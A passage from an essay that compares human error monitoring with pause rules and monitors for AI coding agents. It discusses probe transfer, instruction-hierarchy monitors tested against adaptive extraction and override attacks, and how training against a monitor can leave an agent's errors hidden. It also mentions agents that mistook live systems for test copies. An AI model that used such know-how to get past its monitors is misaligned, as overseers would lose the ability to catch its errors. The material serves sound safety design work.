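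A pause rule also needs to be tested on single decisions. Suppose a signal averages 0.3 standard deviations higher before errors than before correct steps. In a sample of 1,000 of each, the difference would be almost seven standard errors, leaving no reasonable doubt that it exists. But the AUROC would be only 0.58, too low to use the signal to decide whether to hold a particular command.

### Whether one monitor can serve many tasks

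The human brain seems to have something between a single conflict monitor and a separate one for each task, which matters to a designer who would prefer to build one monitor for deletions, payments and emails. Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, reviews recordings from single neurons in the human medial frontal cortex, an area that includes the ACC. People did one task with distracting flankers, one in which the stimulus was incompatible with the response, and one that combined both conflicts. Some neurons responded to conflict in only one task, while others responded to the same kind of conflict in different tasks. When both kinds occurred together, their patterns of activity added up. Badre also describes a study with electrodes inside the brain in which conflict signals did not carry over between any of three tasks, although those electrodes pool the activity of many neurons and could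 blur a shared signal.

In *Multiple partially overlapping neural modules orchestrate conflict processing*, Sabo, Varlet and colleagues (2026) looked for shared patterns in scalp recordings from 507 adults. They trained a classifier to recognise conflict in one task and tested it on another. This worked in both directions between the Stroop task and a task about spotting changes in brightness, but not between the brightness task and the Simon task, in which a letter can appear on the opposite side from the hand that should respond. A classifier for which hand people used worked across all the tasks, so the method could find shared patterns where they existed. How much conflict affected a person's performance in one task barely predicted how much it did in the others, with no correlation above 0.13.

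Error signals may be more general than conflict signals. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks* reports that errors in a visual and an auditory task share a pattern in the positive wave that follows a response.

Probes on language models show a similar mixture, and the results differ sharply between models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to separate right answers from wrong ones on one set of questions, then tested them on other sets. The table gives AUROC scores for three of the models.

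| Model | Same question set | Other sets, after training on one | Other sets, after training on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Mistral's score of 0.39 is worse than guessing, so a pause rule built on that probe would stop the model more readily at right answers than at wrong ones. New probes trained on each set worked well, so the models held information about correctness on every set, but the single-set probe read it in the wrong direction. Training on several sets fixed much of this problem in the newer models.

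Other transfer tests had similarly uneven results. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model beat a constant guess by 18.9 percentage points on the data it was trained on and by 15.2 points on new data, but probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse than a constant guess on new data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) moved probes to a different position in the text. The moved probes worked in a small Gemma model but failed in a small Llama model.

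Probes can also transfer between two tasks much better in one direction than in the other. Kumaran and colleagues trained one probe on trivia and another on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence probe predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934, but the trivia probe scored only 0.587 on the sentence task. Neither probe could predict which changed answers would turn out right on the other task.

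The evidence on programming is more encouraging for a coding agent. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that probes trained on harder programming problems worked well on easier ones, though training on the target problems still gave the best results. Simpler probes may also transfer better to new tasks. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) cut the number of features available to a probe from 2,560 to 250, which raised its AUROC by 0.06 on held-out medical questions, to 0.69, and by 0.04 on reading comprehension, to 0.81.

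A designer should train a monitor on several kinds of work and test it on at least one kind left out of training. If a probe trained on deletions and emails fails on payments, the designer needs to know before the agent makes any. Leaving out kinds of error is also a useful check. The tool-call study divided six categories of mistake into two groups to train probes on one and test them on the other.

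### Information that a model holds but does not use

Even a probe that transfers well may detect something that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Training a probe searches thousands of activations for any pattern that correlates with errors. If hard questions tend to contain rare words, the probe can predict errors from traces of those words, even though nothing in the model represents doubt. Or the model may represent doubt in a form that later layers don't use. To find out whether the detected pattern affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. Kumaran and colleagues did this and found positions that predicted Gemma's verdict but had no influence on it.

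Error signals in the human brain are not always followed by a change in behaviour. In *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, Fu, Sajad and colleagues describe neurons in the medial frontal cortex whose firing changes most about a tenth of a second after a mistake. This activity often, but not always, goes with slower responses on the next trial.

If a program reads the probe and holds the command, the probe only has to predict harm. But a high AUROC is no evidence that the agent will use the information the probe detects to stop by itself.

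### Monitors for conflicting instructions

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a model that could detect a problem without acting on it. An agent receives instructions from its developer, its user and the documents it reads, and when these conflict it should follow the more authoritative source. In one test, the developer's instructions told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7 percent of the time when one unrelated exchange came in between, and never when there were eight. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it was almost always right.

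They built two monitors from this ability, both using the same model without extra training. An input monitor checks the request while the model is writing a draft. If it finds a conflict, the program discards the draft, adds a warning and starts again. An output monitor reads the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a more authoritative instruction. The table shows how often each monitor detected a real conflict, and how often it warned of one when there was none. "Rules" are instructions about format or wording, and "safety" covers attempts to extract protected information or override the developer.

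| Model | Task | Input monitor: detected | Input monitor: needless | Output monitor: detected | Output monitor: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | Rules | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rules | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3 | Rules | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | Safety | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safety | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |
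| GPT-5.3 | Safety | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

The needless rates exclude warnings that a judge considered defensible, so the total interruption rate would be higher. The output monitor's figures show how often it classified the request as a conflict, which doesn't always lead to a rewrite.

The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common conflicts are. If 1 percent of requests contained a conflict over rules, about 84 percent of the input monitor's warnings would be correct for Gemma, 29 percent for GPT-5.3 and 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though all three detect at least 98 percent of the conflicts.

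Kariyappa and Suh measured outcomes as well as warnings, and found that the output monitor reduced rule violations by 81 to 99 percent, depending on the model. On requests without a conflict, the input monitor raised Gemma's median response time by 17 percent and the output monitor raised it by 48 percent, while the share of correct responses fell by about half a percentage point or less. A fixed reminder to follow the more authoritative instruction also removed many of the violations, so part of the benefit does not depend on detection. Reviewing any draft a second time might have caught some of the same violations, but the study did not test random pauses or using the same amount of computation in another way.

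The monitors were less effective against an attacking model that could revise its request up to eight times after seeing how the target responded. The input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56 percent for Gemma and 45 percent for GPT-5.3. It flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, so most of these failures occurred after a warning. The output monitor flagged far fewer of the successful attacks because it classified the drafts as harmless. A designer needs to know whether a monitor flagged the successful attacks to decide whether to improve the detection or the response to a warning.

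### Training against a monitor

A monitor can also lose its value if developers use its warnings to train the agent. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of an agent's 100 errors, but only 20 errors after developers reward the agent for triggering fewer warnings. The agent may now make only 25 errors, with the monitor still catching 80 percent of them, or it may still make 100, with the monitor catching 20 percent. Training rewards both results equally, and developers cannot tell from the warnings alone which one occurred.

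A designer who tries ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest warnings can unintentionally favour a version whose errors the monitor misses. Training for other goals can also change a signal, as it did with the word "wait" in reasoning traces. Attackers can apply similar pressure from outside, as the revised attacks on Kariyappa and Suh's monitors show. For GPT-5.3, the best monitor reduced violations by 86 percent when the requests were fixed and successful attacks by 45 percent when the attacker could adapt, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

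The designer can guard against this by not using the monitor's warnings in the training reward or to choose between versions of the model. The designer also needs to count actual harm without relying on the monitor, for example by comparing the disk before and after each task, and should measure hits and false alarms again whenever the model changes. If warnings fall by three quarters but the number of lost files does not, the agent has become harder to monitor, and the old threshold no longer gives the same rates of hits and false alarms.

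## Where the comparison between people and models fails

Participants in a flanker experiment know which key goes with which arrow, so their errors are failures to do something they intended and were able to do. An agent can also err by pursuing the wrong aim, and it may then write a harmful command with correct syntax and no hesitation. The laboratory tasks provide little evidence about errors of that kind.

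### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists distinguish slips, which are actions that differ from what a person intended, from mistakes, which are actions that follow from a faulty plan. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) analysed about 1,000 incidents and excluded faulty goals and decisions. In one example, a driver sets out for the fish shop but follows the familiar route home instead.

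People catch many of their slips, which Norman took as evidence of a monitor separate from the process that performs the action. This monitor has to compare the action with the intention at the same level of detail. One driver wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". When the passenger seemed confused, the driver said "window" again. Norman suggests that the driver was monitoring the pronunciation of the word rather than the choice of word.

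Similarly, when a deletion fails, an agent may read the error message, correct the syntax and try again without considering whether it should delete the directory at all. A pause rule therefore needs to check whether the command does what the current step requires, whether the step belongs in the plan, and whether the plan matches the user's request.

Only the comparison with the user's request is likely to catch a mistake. Suppose the agent reads "free some disk space" as permission to remove anything the tests don't use. Deleting `data_old` then fits both the step and the plan, few other tokens are probable, and the outcome matches the agent's prediction. Norman concludes that a monitor of this kind can't detect an intention that was wrong from the start. The psychologist James Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, wrote that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can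 go unnoticed for long periods, partly because it is often unclear what the ideal plan would have been. Rabbitt's participants reported most of their errors, but those were slips, so a designer shouldn't expect similar rates for an agent's mistakes.

Reason divided errors into three types. The table gives an invented example of each for the coding agent.

| Type of error | Example | What could reveal it |
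|---|---|---|
| Skill-based slip | The agent plans to delete `build_old` but writes `data_old` | Comparing the command with the plan |
| Rule-based mistake | It assumes that any directory ending in `_old` holds leftovers | Looking inside the directory |
| Knowledge-based mistake | It wrongly works out that a new storage system keeps backups | Restoring a test file, or asking someone who knows the system |

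Some errors fall between slips and mistakes. Norman describes a text editor in which typing "edit" inserted the word into the manuscript in one mode, but in another mode destroyed the manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. The person typed exactly what they intended, but Norman counts this as a slip because they misjudged the situation. An agent can make the same error when it mistakes a live system for a test copy, as some agents did in 2026. The program that runs the agent's commands usually has a record of which system it is connected to, so it should check this itself instead of relying on the agent.

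Norman also collected cases in which people thought of doing something and later believed they had done it, such as asking a colleague to make more coffee. An agent might likewise write that it will back up the records first, then delete them as though the backup existed. The program can prevent this by checking that the backup exists instead of relying on the agent's account.

### Conflict between intuitions

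Research on reasoning offers a better test of whether people sense that something is wrong when they believe a wrong answer. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) describes a task in which people choose one of two trays of marbles and win a prize if they draw a red marble from it. The small tray has 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray has 100, nine of them red. People often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although the small one gives a better chance. In a control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it has both more red marbles and a higher proportion of them.

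If people who choose wrongly had no sense of the proportions, they should respond the same way to both versions. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) found in *Biased but in Doubt* that people were less confident in wrong intuitive answers to other kinds of conflict problems. Later studies often found that people also responded more slowly.

De Neys argues that these results solve a puzzle about what starts deliberation. If only slow thinking can produce the right answer, a person would have to think slowly to discover that the quick answer conflicts with it. De Neys proposes that both answers often come to mind quickly, and that people deliberate when the two are about equally strong. With strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1, uncertainty is

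U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it. The table compares U with the simplified measure of conflict from the 2001 model, which is the product of the two strengths.

| Strengths of two answers | Product | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

U is also high when nothing comes to mind, which is a good time for an agent to stop and look for information, but the product is then zero. Both measures are low when one wrong answer is strong and no other answer competes with it, so a quick signal can warn only about alternatives that come to mind quickly.

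People can also feel little doubt about a wrong answer. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) used problems like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. In one experiment, 59 students solved an average of 1.86 out of three such problems but thought they had solved 2.41. In two experiments, students were as confident in wrong answers to these problems as in right answers to general knowledge questions. They were even more confident when they solved these problems correctly, so their confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But most of the wrong answers would have passed a confidence threshold set on general knowledge questions.

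Mata cites research in which people became less confident after thinking of answers that others might give. A program could similarly ask an agent to list what else `data_old` might contain before deciding whether to delete it. Unlike asking "are you sure?", this gives the agent alternatives to consider.

### How well the reasoning results hold up

People's confidence sometimes rises, rather than falls, when belief and logic conflict. In *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) studied arguments such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, so researchers usually class the argument as a conflict between belief and logic. In an experiment with 94 students, conflict lowered average confidence in valid arguments from 76 to 69 out of 100. For invalid arguments, average confidence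 was higher with conflict (72) than without it (66).

The students apparently found both kinds of argument convincing. When they judged arguments about made-up words under time pressure, they accepted 73 percent of the valid ones and 66 percent of the invalid ones. If the rose argument seems valid and its conclusion seems true, a person has no conflict to detect. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* had found a similar reversal in response times in 2018. People gave wrong answers to arguments of this form about 1.3 seconds faster than they gave right answers to the matching problems without conflict.

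These results suggest that people detect disagreement among their own inclinations, which only sometimes coincides with an error. A signal from an agent's activations could have the same limitation, so designers have to test it against actual errors rather than situations that merely seem to them to involve conflict.

Other findings depend on the materials. One common problem describes a group of 995 doctors and five nurses, then describes a member who sounds like a nurse. *Conflict detection in dual-process theory*, a master's thesis, varied these proportions over five experiments and concluded that people responded more slowly to conflict only when the proportions were extreme. In *Recognizing biased reasoning*, Janssen, Velinga and de Neys found that people were less confident under conflict on new tasks, but response time was a less reliable measure. In *Conflict detection across various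 probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026), fewer people detected conflict as problems became more complex, which is when an agent most needs a warning. The paper also reports little evidence that the same people detected conflict on different tasks.

Deliberation may also matter less to people than proponents of these theories once assumed. In a large study that De Neys cites, time pressure and other constraints lowered accuracy on classic problems only from 62 to 52 percent, because many people who answer correctly do so immediately. This result doesn't imply that deliberation helps models only modestly, since QwQ-32B did much worse at competition mathematics when prompted to skip its reasoning.

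### Moral conflict

In moral dilemmas, people may feel torn even though neither choice is an error. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save five, or five to save one. Refusing to kill conflicts with saving the most lives only in the first case. People were less confident in their answers to that case, and a demanding memory task did not reduce the effect, which suggests that they noticed the conflict without much deliberation.

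The evidence about what deliberation then does is weaker. According to an influential theory, deliberation makes people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined experiments that limited or encouraged deliberation, with 14,003 participants in total. The average effect was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, describes later studies that did not reproduce the response times that originally supported it.

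Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non-Dilemma Contexts*, combined brain scans from 50 articles. Dilemmas activated a region often associated with conflict monitoring, and others associated with understanding what people think, more consistently than clear moral violations did. However, the comparison used a lenient statistical threshold, and the tasks differed in more than conflict. In the dilemmas, participants often decided what they would do themselves, while in the other tasks they usually judged somebody else.

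Clear violations matter more for a pause rule. A decent person feels little conflict about refusing to kill for money, but a ruthless person may also feel little conflict about agreeing. Similarly, an agent that treats an attack as acceptable and one that always rules it out could both show low conflict, so a designer can't replace a list of forbidden actions with a measure of moral conflict.

Even if an agent detects a moral conflict, more reasoning may not resolve it. De Neys notes that people sometimes use deliberation to find arguments for what they already want to do, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that models do much the same. When a user's instruction conflicts with a colleague's privacy, an agent would use a pause better by asking someone with the authority to decide.

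### Why effort is costly

People dislike exerting control, and psychologists disagree about why. One theory is that control draws on a limited resource. Early studies found that people did worse after a tiring task, but a replication in more than 20 laboratories, published in 2016, found almost no such effect. Another theory is that effort feels unpleasant because the mind could be doing something more valuable. A third is that different tasks interfere when they use the same mental representations, so concentrating on one prevents a person from doing others.

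A model doesn't tire, and given the same text, its thousandth check works as well as its first. Checking takes computing time from other users who need the same computer, but not when the computer would otherwise be idle. Models also have a partial counterpart to interference in people, because whatever an agent writes during a pause stays in its text and can impair its later work. A program can avoid this by running the check in a separate copy of the agent and returning only the result.

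The time of day can also change when a check is worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, with an error that loses 1,000 units, a check was worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeded 2 percent. If the agent works overnight and nobody is waiting, the check might use 1 unit instead of 10, which lowers the threshold to 0.5 percent. But a false alarm could then hold up the work until morning. If that loses 500 units instead of 20, the threshold rises to 7.8 percent. An unattended agent should therefore make more of the checks it can resolve alone, and carry on with other work while it waits for a person.

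How reluctant a model is to reason for long depends partly on how developers train it. A penalty on tokens can make it more reluctant, and without any penalty or limit it may have no reason to stop. People's reluctance to think hard is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent should think. It is still a good basis for deciding how many requests the agent should send, because the user has to read them and will avoid effort as other people do.

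### What carries over to the next action

People keep processing a choice after they make it, and physical actions take time, so they can sometimes catch an error before completing the action. One of Norman's subjects noticed the error just before pouring tea into a can of tomatoes. Deleting files offers no similar chance unless the program creates one, for example by listing the files a command would remove before removing any of them.

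People also carry adjustments from one trial to the next without trying to remember them. In the 2001 model of the flanker task, these adjustments fade quickly, with only about 3 percent left after five trials. An agent can carry caution forward in its text, where a sentence saying that it almost deleted the wrong directory stays word for word until the program removes it.

Programs that run language models usually keep the activations computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. These stored activations can contain signs of doubt that a probe could detect but the agent never put into words. When the text becomes too long, many programs replace it with a summary and discard the old activations. These signs are then lost unless the program has recorded the probe's reading. A new session also begins without any caution from the last one, unless the program supplies a record or developers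 retrain the model.

A stored rule has the opposite problem. It doesn't fade by itself, so the designer has to decide how much evidence is enough to relax it. Even after 300 harmless deletions in a row, an error rate of nearly 1 percent is still plausible.

A good memory does not ensure good control either. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that language models usually exceeded typical human scores on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Higher scores were not associated with better performance on other tests of control, and the researchers suggest that models have difficulty suppressing automatic responses. An agent may delete `data_old` even if it can accurately repeat the user's warning about it.

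### Copying, rerunning and looking inside

Psychologists can't make a person face the same choice twice with no memory of the first time, so they compare different problems. Those problems can differ in other ways, such as extreme proportions or misleading arguments, which could distort the research on conflict. But a designer can save an agent's state just before a command, run the agent from there a hundred times with a pause and a hundred times without one, and compare the results.

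Researchers can also run stronger tests on a model because they have access to its internals. Studies of brain damage depend on injuries that vary from patient to patient, while Kumaran and colleagues could change Gemma's activity at a position they chose. Human research is still useful for choosing what to test, but researchers should experiment directly on the model to determine whether a signal works.

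Copying also creates a risk that has no close human parallel. If 10,000 copies of an agent each delete one directory, and each deletion has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying something valuable, we should expect about ten losses. The operator can stop the remaining deletions after discovering the first loss if they happen one after another, but not if they all happen within a minute. A trial with 100 copies would probably give no warning, since it has a 90 percent chance of producing no losses. The operator should therefore limit how many copies can take the same irreversible action at once, and be able to pause that action in all of them. This shared control also helps after an accident, because one change to the agent's rules protects every copy, whereas people have to learn from the accident individually.

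### Whether a designer needs the neuroscience

A sceptic could accept every recommendation so far and still deny that brain research contributed to any of them. Signal detection theory measures how good a warning is, and decision theory sets the threshold for acting on it. The sequential test, Soar's impasses and the value of computation all predate the 2001 conflict model, and none of them depends on what the anterior cingulate cortex does.

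No human experiment supplies a threshold for deleting a directory, a suitable length for a pause or the best layer for a probe. Human research is more useful for finding failures that simple calculations leave out. These calculations usually assume that a system acts on its warnings, but people don't always do so. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who put the chain on a door while thinking all the time that this was not what they wanted to do. Detection can succeed while control fails, so a test that records only the final action can't show which of them failed.

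Suppose an agent faces 100 harmful commands. It gives a warning before 85 of them but stops only 40 of those. A perfect detector would add 15 warnings, and if the agent acted on them at its current rate, it would stop about seven more commands. Making the program hold every command that triggers a warning would instead stop 45 more, even with the current detector. The human cases give engineers a reason to look for this gap between warning and stopping before an accident, although they could find it without psychology and experiments on models have now shown it directly.

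Researchers also distinguish between people slowing down, refocusing and becoming distracted after an error, which a simple calculation would not separate. These effects suggest three tests for an agent: whether it merely writes more, whether it consults better evidence, and whether the interruption makes it lose track of the task.
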